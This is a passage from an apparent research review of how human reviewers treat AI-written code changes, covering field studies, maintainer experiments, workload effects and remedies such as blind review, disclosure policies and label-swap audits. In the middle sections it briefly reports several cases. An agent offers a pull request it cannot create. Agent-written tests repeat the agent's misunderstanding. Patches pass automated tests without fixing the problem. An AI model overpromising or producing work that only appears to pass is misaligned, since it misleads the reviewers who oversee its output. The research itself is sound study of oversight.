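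If trust in automation makes people lenient, reviewers should approve more of an agent's work as they get used to it. Dissanayake's small experiment on silent defects showed no such trend among people who often delegated work to agents, but a much larger field study did. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025 and had written 11,429 reviews in total. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments.

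Approval of human work in the same projects fell as approval of agents' work rose. In January 2025, reviewers approved the change in 37.8% of reviews of people's work and 30.7% of reviews of agents' work. By June, the figure for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the figure for agents. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both figures should have risen.

Reviewers' comments on specific lines of agents' code also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people were inspecting the code less, out of habit, rather than sensibly adjusting their trust. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more changes and has less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026),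 a later study of the same question, again found that approvals rose with experience, but didn't find the predicted shift towards lower-effort comments.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the agents were updated during 2025. However, they found that approval depended on how many reviews a person had done rather than on the date, which is evidence against general improvement in the agents as the main cause. The size of the pull requests also barely changed. Experienced reviewers may still have been getting better work from the same agents. The person reviewing an agent's change often requested it, and with practice people learn which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them.

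The fall in approvals of human work may have a similar explanation. If teams increasingly gave easy tasks to agents, people would have been left with the hard ones, and reviewers would have approved less of their work without becoming stricter. So the trends could reflect a sensible division of labor rather than growing leniency towards AI.

### Changes that no person reviews

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement. When a team merges a change that nobody reviewed, the leniency is the team's rather than a reviewer's.

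Many of these projects may review human work just as lightly, so this may not be the neglect that critics complain about. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, most of the difference disappeared.

| Same projects | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
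| Some visible human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it, as a share of those with a review | 8.1% | 25.2% |

Agents' work was slightly more likely than human work to get a review, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. The difference was that people usually reviewed an agent's change alongside an AI reviewer. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, though a maintainer may have read it carefully and approved it without commenting. An unreviewed change does no harm unless somebody merges it, and these figures don't show how often that happened.

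In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) counted only merged changes and followed them over time. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. They contrast this with the weakening oversight that Yu's team describes, but both trends could be real, because many of the additional reviews may be quick approvals of routine changes that teams used to merge unread.

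In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, agents' pull requests got more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests similarly lacked independent review. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging leniency, since someone who wrote the prompt may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

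Two other studies found less review of AI-assisted work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors who owned little of the project's code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for work done without AI. This difference would make sense if these contributors mostly used AI for small, safe fixes, but the study leaves the types of task for future research.

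### Longer conversations

When people do comment on agents' code, the exchanges last longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a particular block of code. Among conversations started by a person, those about agent-written code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. In most of the others, a person or an AI agent reviewed human-written code.

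More rounds of review don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny, because agents often reply to comments and some of their replies create more work. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then explained that it couldn't create one. The exasperated reviewer asked it to say so before making such offers. The reviewer put in more effort than usual, but much of it went into managing the agent.

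Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. They were trying to understand the code in 17% of their comments on agents' work and 31% of their comments on people's. They may have been content not to understand agents' code, they may not have expected a useful explanation from an agent, or they may have already known the purpose of the change because they had requested it. They were more likely to propose an improvement to agents' work without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments, compared with 12% for people's work).

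After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of conversations about agents' code ended with a related change, compared with 47.6% for people's code. The lower rate for agents doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers dropped their objections, because two-thirds of the conversations with agents continued beyond that round. Zhong and colleagues also counted a conversation as having no related change if the team never merged the pull request, so in some of those conversations the team had rejected the code.

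### Maintainers who weren't told the source

Experienced maintainers can be hard on AI code even when nobody tells them that an AI wrote it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects and automated tests check the fixes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes.

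The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had originally merged all of them. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

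METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they knew that some were by people. They may have guessed which, since METR acknowledges that AI code has recognizable patterns and that the maintainers could have remembered the human patches. Still, no label prompted them to be harsh, and they cited faults in the code as their reasons for rejecting patches.

The comparison with human patches is unfair because the human authors had usually revised their work after feedback, while the AI agents had only one attempt. The latest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind current ones. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI.

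The conditions of the review matter more to the question of leniency than the models do. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and the human patches they saw changed only about 17 lines on average. These maintainers had good reason to be careful. A team that trusts passing tests, or has no time to look further, would merge many changes that these maintainers rejected, even if it didn't favor AI.

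### More code for the same reviewers

The best evidence of how extra volume affects review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, and monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

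More people were also submitting code, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, and human review became thinner.

| Share of all pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
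| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but gave twice as many silent approvals as before. These approvals made up almost all of the additional human reviewing.

This wasn't because reviewers went easier on work with the AI label. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, and were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The company's labels weren't random, so the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Still, the comparison gives no sign of leniency, even though silent approvals had doubled at the company.

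Reduced review also had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but reverts are a crude measure. People have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and with less review, fewer people are looking. Fast growth in output also lowers the share, because reverts of last month's changes are divided by this month's larger total. And teams seldom revert code for being duplicated or hard to maintain. The figures therefore rule out an obvious disaster, but bad code could still be building up gradually.

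A simple calculation with invented figures shows how volume alone can make review lax. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a week, divided equally among the changes in the queue, and a fifth of all changes are flawed, whoever wrote them. After t minutes of reading, the chance that the reviewer has found the flaw in a flawed change is

1 − e^(−t/20)

With this formula, every 14 minutes or so of reading halves the chance that the flaw is still hidden.

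| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 10 by people | 2 by people, 18 by AI |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 |
| Share of flawed changes approved | 22% | 47% |
| Flawed changes approved per week | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The number of changes has doubled, but the number of flawed ones the reviewer approves has more than quadrupled. The reviewer treats AI and human work identically in each period, so the leniency effect is zero. But most of the human changes came from the quieter period. A researcher who pooled the two periods would therefore find that the reviewer approved 47% of flawed AI changes and only 26% of flawed human ones, and could mistake that 21-point gap for strong favoritism towards AI.

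The changes reviewers have to read are also getting longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests, each at the new median size, has about 3.5 times as many lines to read. One of Rahman's respondents wrote that AI's large changes made it "easier to get overwhelmed by sheer volume".

A long queue could lower reviewers' threshold for accepting code as well as their sensitivity to its flaws. Requesting changes means reading the code again later, so a reviewer with thirty more pull requests waiting may approve it despite a small doubt. This could also explain why people who say in a survey that they would refuse approval give it at work.

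If workload is the main cause, human-written changes should get less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that they do. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on the rest. Most of the decline was therefore common to both kinds of work.

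Yu and colleagues found that approvals of AI work rose while approvals of human work fell in the same projects, which workload can't so easily explain. Their data are the best sign so far of leniency specific to AI, but they include no measure of quality, so better agents or easier tasks could also explain the rise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same reviewer's decisions in the same week on AI and human changes of similar size, difficulty and known quality.

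## Ways to hold both kinds of work to one standard

The right remedy depends on why reviewers treat AI work differently. Hiding the author's name can keep a label from influencing a reviewer's judgment, but it won't help a reviewer who has 15 minutes to read a code change that needs an hour. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on generated code, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks.

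### Hiding the source

Reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a change can't judge it on that basis. Hiding the source would also remove other biases about authors, such as the lower ratings that Microsoft engineers gave to code from people with junior job titles. Hiding it may be fairly easy because, according to Jarmak (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the 28 developers in Tang and colleagues' experiment were unreliable at recognizing generated code without help.

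Knowing the source seemed to help the developers in that experiment, though it also raised their mental workload. Reviewers can use the source to decide what to check, such as duplicated functions in an agent's change. They also need to know who can answer their questions.

A team could keep much of this information by hiding the source only at first. The reviewer would read the change, list its faults and record a decision. The team would then reveal the source. The reviewer could ask more questions, but could change the decision only by naming a specific problem, such as a missing test. This second step might give reviewers the impression that the source should matter, as in Iannone and colleagues' experiment on security patches.

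### Disclosing the source

Disclosure keeps information about AI use available, but people who admit to using AI often lose some trust, so they have a reason to hide it. Many projects ask for disclosure anyway. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that these projects use it to adjust how they review a change. For example, the Spec Kit project's policy says that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

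Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and organizations. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure of AI use is mandatory under 48.8% of the policies and optional under 4.6%, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure.

Projects also disagree about what to disclose. Actual Budget accepts a short note when AI produced a significant part of a change. RustPython asks for the name of the tool and the extent of its use, in both the pull request and the commit messages. Kornia asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". These three options are clearer than an "AI-assisted" label alone, and Kornia promises not to punish people for misjudging the boundary between the last two.

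Other projects don't want AI credited. The Requests project tells contributors to remove LLM co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examines the instruction files that projects write for agents. Of the projects with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 1.9% prohibit disclosure and 5.8% require it.

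Few contributors disclose AI use, even where projects ask them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that in the median of eight scientific Python projects that request disclosure, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The median was 0.43% across 11 quantum computing projects, three of which request disclosure. AI probably contributed to many more of these changes, so a team can't assume that an unlabelled change is human-written.

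Concealment can also lead maintainers to reject work on suspicion. The Deno project says that it doesn't penalize AI use but will reject pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. A contributor who wrote good code by hand could therefore have it rejected because of a wrong guess. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines pull requests that maintainers dismissed as "AI slop", or low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of them for breaking an AI policy or because of the author's profile. The study doesn't settle whether code quality explains these judgments.

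The developers of GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued about these incentives in July 2026 while drafting an AI policy. Moritz Angermann (2026) objected that contributors who disclosed AI use would get stricter reviews, while those who hid it would get ordinary ones unless someone found out. He wrote that the policy "codifies a bias" but stops short of a ban.

Julian Ospald admitted that he distrusted patches written with a lot of AI help, but argued that disclosure protected their authors from his bias because it let him "just walk away and have someone else look at the patch". Another developer, Sebastian, thought the problem was "the output, not who produced it". After two days of discussion, the two main opponents proposed *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* (2026), which sets out values for the project.

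Ospald's approach of stepping aside is a practical remedy only for biases that reviewers notice in themselves. It may also make reviews too lenient, because if everyone who dislikes AI code steps aside, only people who like it will review it.

Projects can reduce the incentive to conceal AI use by asking everyone for the same evidence. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that disclosure makes AI use visible, but that reviewers also need rules about what evidence a change must include. If every author has to show a test that failed before the change and passes after it, disclosing AI use adds no extra work. One maintainer in Hora's data similarly used the phrase "gate contributions on evidence, not permission" to describe a policy revision.

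### Getting reviewers to check

Some reviewers excuse a fault because the code is "good for a machine", and others trust code more when it is tidily formatted. To guard against both, a team can list the requirements for a change before anyone reads it, and apply the same list whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For a billing change, the requirements might be that refunds reduce the balance and that no customer data appears in the logs.

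The criteria need to be specific. Telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's instructions made no difference, and readers who were told to judge a story's coherence still rated it lower when it was labeled as AI-written. Jarmak suggests questions that reviewers can answer only with evidence, such as which access rule changed and which test shows that a forbidden request still fails.

Teams can also make reviewers think before they see the AI's reasoning. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that a person thinks it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.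 The others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

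Forcing helped people reject bad advice, but on questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. It didn't significantly improve their overall score, probably because they also rejected some good advice. Judging from the averages, people accepted correct advice about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. They still got better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ rising from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, and they became more reluctant to accept either.

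The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, so a team that judges such a step by user satisfaction may drop one that works.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This second result fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, and suggests that teams should make checks easier as well as interrupt hasty approvals.

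A code reviewer could write down a verdict and the most likely fault before reading the explanation from the agent or colleague who wrote the code, or any comments from an AI reviewer. This takes time, so a team might require it only for changes where a bug would do serious harm.

Independent tests make checking more effective. If an AI agent misunderstands a requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake. For example, an agent that ignores refunds may write a test that checks that a refund leaves the balance unchanged. Someone who writes the test from the requirements, without reading the code, is more likely to expose the error. A second AI could do this cheaply, but it might misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. Human programmers also repeat their misunderstandings in their tests, so their code needs independent tests too.

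Planted errors show reviewers how much they miss. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, although practice may have helped. Planted errors can also help a team estimate how many real faults there are:

real faults ≈ real faults found / share of planted faults found

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults (60%) and 6 real faults in 100 AI-written changes, those changes probably contain closer to 10 real faults. Repeating the calculation for human-written changes would show whether AI work is faulty more often and therefore deserves closer checking. The method relies on planted faults being as hard to find as real ones, so copies of past bugs are better than invented mistakes.

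Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' work rose with experience. They propose that teams rotate reviewers and have someone re-examine changes from long runs of approvals, but they haven't tested either idea. Rotation could backfire if reviewers lose what they have learned about an agent's usual mistakes.

### Smaller changes and layered review

Reviewers also miss faults because the code is too complicated, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment, or because there is too much of it. A limit on the size of a change should help with both kinds of work, but only if the team also limits the total, because ten changes of 100 lines contain as much code as one change of 1,000. The Kilo Code project asks contributors to keep at most three pull requests open at once. Such limits made up only 3 of the 188 measures against AI slop that Hora and colleagues counted.

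When a change has to be large, a review tool could direct attention to its riskiest parts. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, designed in workshops with 17 practitioners. The reviewer starts with an overview, which might include a diagram of the affected parts of the program and an explanation of the main decisions. The next level covers one file at a time and estimates the risk of each change, partly from how rarely people have edited that file or line. A separate AI "judge" marks possible problems with traffic-light colors. At the last level, the reviewer reads the change in chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be merged without breaking the program.

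Forty-three practitioners watched an animated demonstration and rated the three levels between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort. But 35% of the practitioners had taken part in the earlier workshops, and nobody used the tool to look for bugs. It might save effort by helping reviewers find the important code, or by encouraging them to skip whatever the judge marks green. A test would have to include faults in the green sections to show which.

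### A person who can answer for the change

These steps don't give a reviewer someone to question about a change, or someone to fix it later. Many projects therefore make a person responsible for AI-assisted work. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of policies hold the human contributor accountable and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing or explaining the code. They also found that 27.8% forbid AI-written communication, which makes it harder for contributors to pass a reviewer's questions straight to a chatbot.

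Programmers can put their names on a pull request without understanding the code in it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) finds that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, can improve programmers' performance on a task without improving their understanding of the code as much. The paper suggests that assistants could ask programmers to predict a test's result before running it. A reviewer could likewise choose an unusual case and ask the programmer what the code will do. This is a harder test than asking for an explanation, which an AI could have written.

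The owner also needs the time and authority to act. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go only to people who can control the outcome, and describes her own approval queue, which some scripts could bypass when a component was missing. A developer who can't delay a release also has little control over whether a faulty change goes out. For human-written code, the author is usually the obvious owner, but a team should name someone else if the author is about to leave.

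### An audit that a team can run

A team can test itself for a double standard by running a label-swap experiment. It first collects changes that the reviewers haven't seen, some sound and some with planted faults serious enough to justify rejection. It then randomly labels each change as the work of an AI agent or of a developer on another team. Naming a well-known colleague instead would mix the effect of the label with the effect of that person's reputation.

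Each reviewer sees a change only once, decides whether to approve it and lists any faults. The team also records how long they spend on it. The team should tell reviewers beforehand that some changes will contain planted faults and that some author details may be false. This warning may make them more careful than usual, but it applies to both labels. The team must also prevent anyone from merging the test changes, and should explain the experiment afterwards.

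Suppose the team wants to detect a leniency effect of 17 points, with reviewers accepting 60% of flawed changes under the AI label and 43% under the human label. The number of judgments it needs for each label is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.43, and p̄ is their average, 0.515. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. With these values,

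n = [1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.696]² / 0.17² ≈ 134.3

The team therefore needs about 135 judgments of flawed changes under each label, or 270 in total. It also needs judgments of sound changes to measure sensitivity and the acceptance threshold.

This calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, as if 270 different people each judged one flawed change. Repeated judgments by one reviewer contain less new information, because a strict reviewer tends to reject most changes and a lenient one tends to accept them. In the extreme case, one person could make all 270 judgments, but the result would describe only that person. If each reviewer sees only one label, the required number becomes

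135 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of flawed changes each reviewer judges and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. If each reviewer judges ten changes and ρ is 0.1, the team needs about 257 judgments per label, from 26 reviewers for each.

Showing each reviewer both labels can reduce the number of reviewers needed, because a strict reviewer is strict under both. The team still needs a reasonable number, since the label may affect some reviewers more than others. Seeing both labels may also help reviewers guess the study's purpose. The team should use many different faults, because one very obvious fault will get the same verdict from almost everyone. Mixed-effects models can account for similarities between verdicts from the same reviewer or on the same fault. Buçinca and colleagues used these models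 because each participant worked under two of the experiment's conditions, so the measurements weren't all independent.

The lists of faults and the time records help the team choose a remedy.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers list the fault but approve the change more often under the AI label | A lower standard for AI work | Written acceptance criteria |
| Reviewers miss more faults and spend less time under the AI label | Less checking of AI work | Recording a verdict first, independent tests |
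| Reviewers reject more sound changes under the AI label | Bias against AI work | Hiding the source until the first decision |
| Reviewers miss many faults under both labels | Heavy workload or complicated code | Smaller changes and fewer of them |

Even 135 independent judgments per label give only a rough estimate. If reviewers accept 81 flawed changes under the AI label and 58 under the human label, the leniency effect is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 29. If they accept about half under each label, the team still can't rule out an effect of up to 12 points in either direction. Most teams are too small to collect this many judgments quickly, so they would have to combine their results with other teams' or spread the audit over several months.
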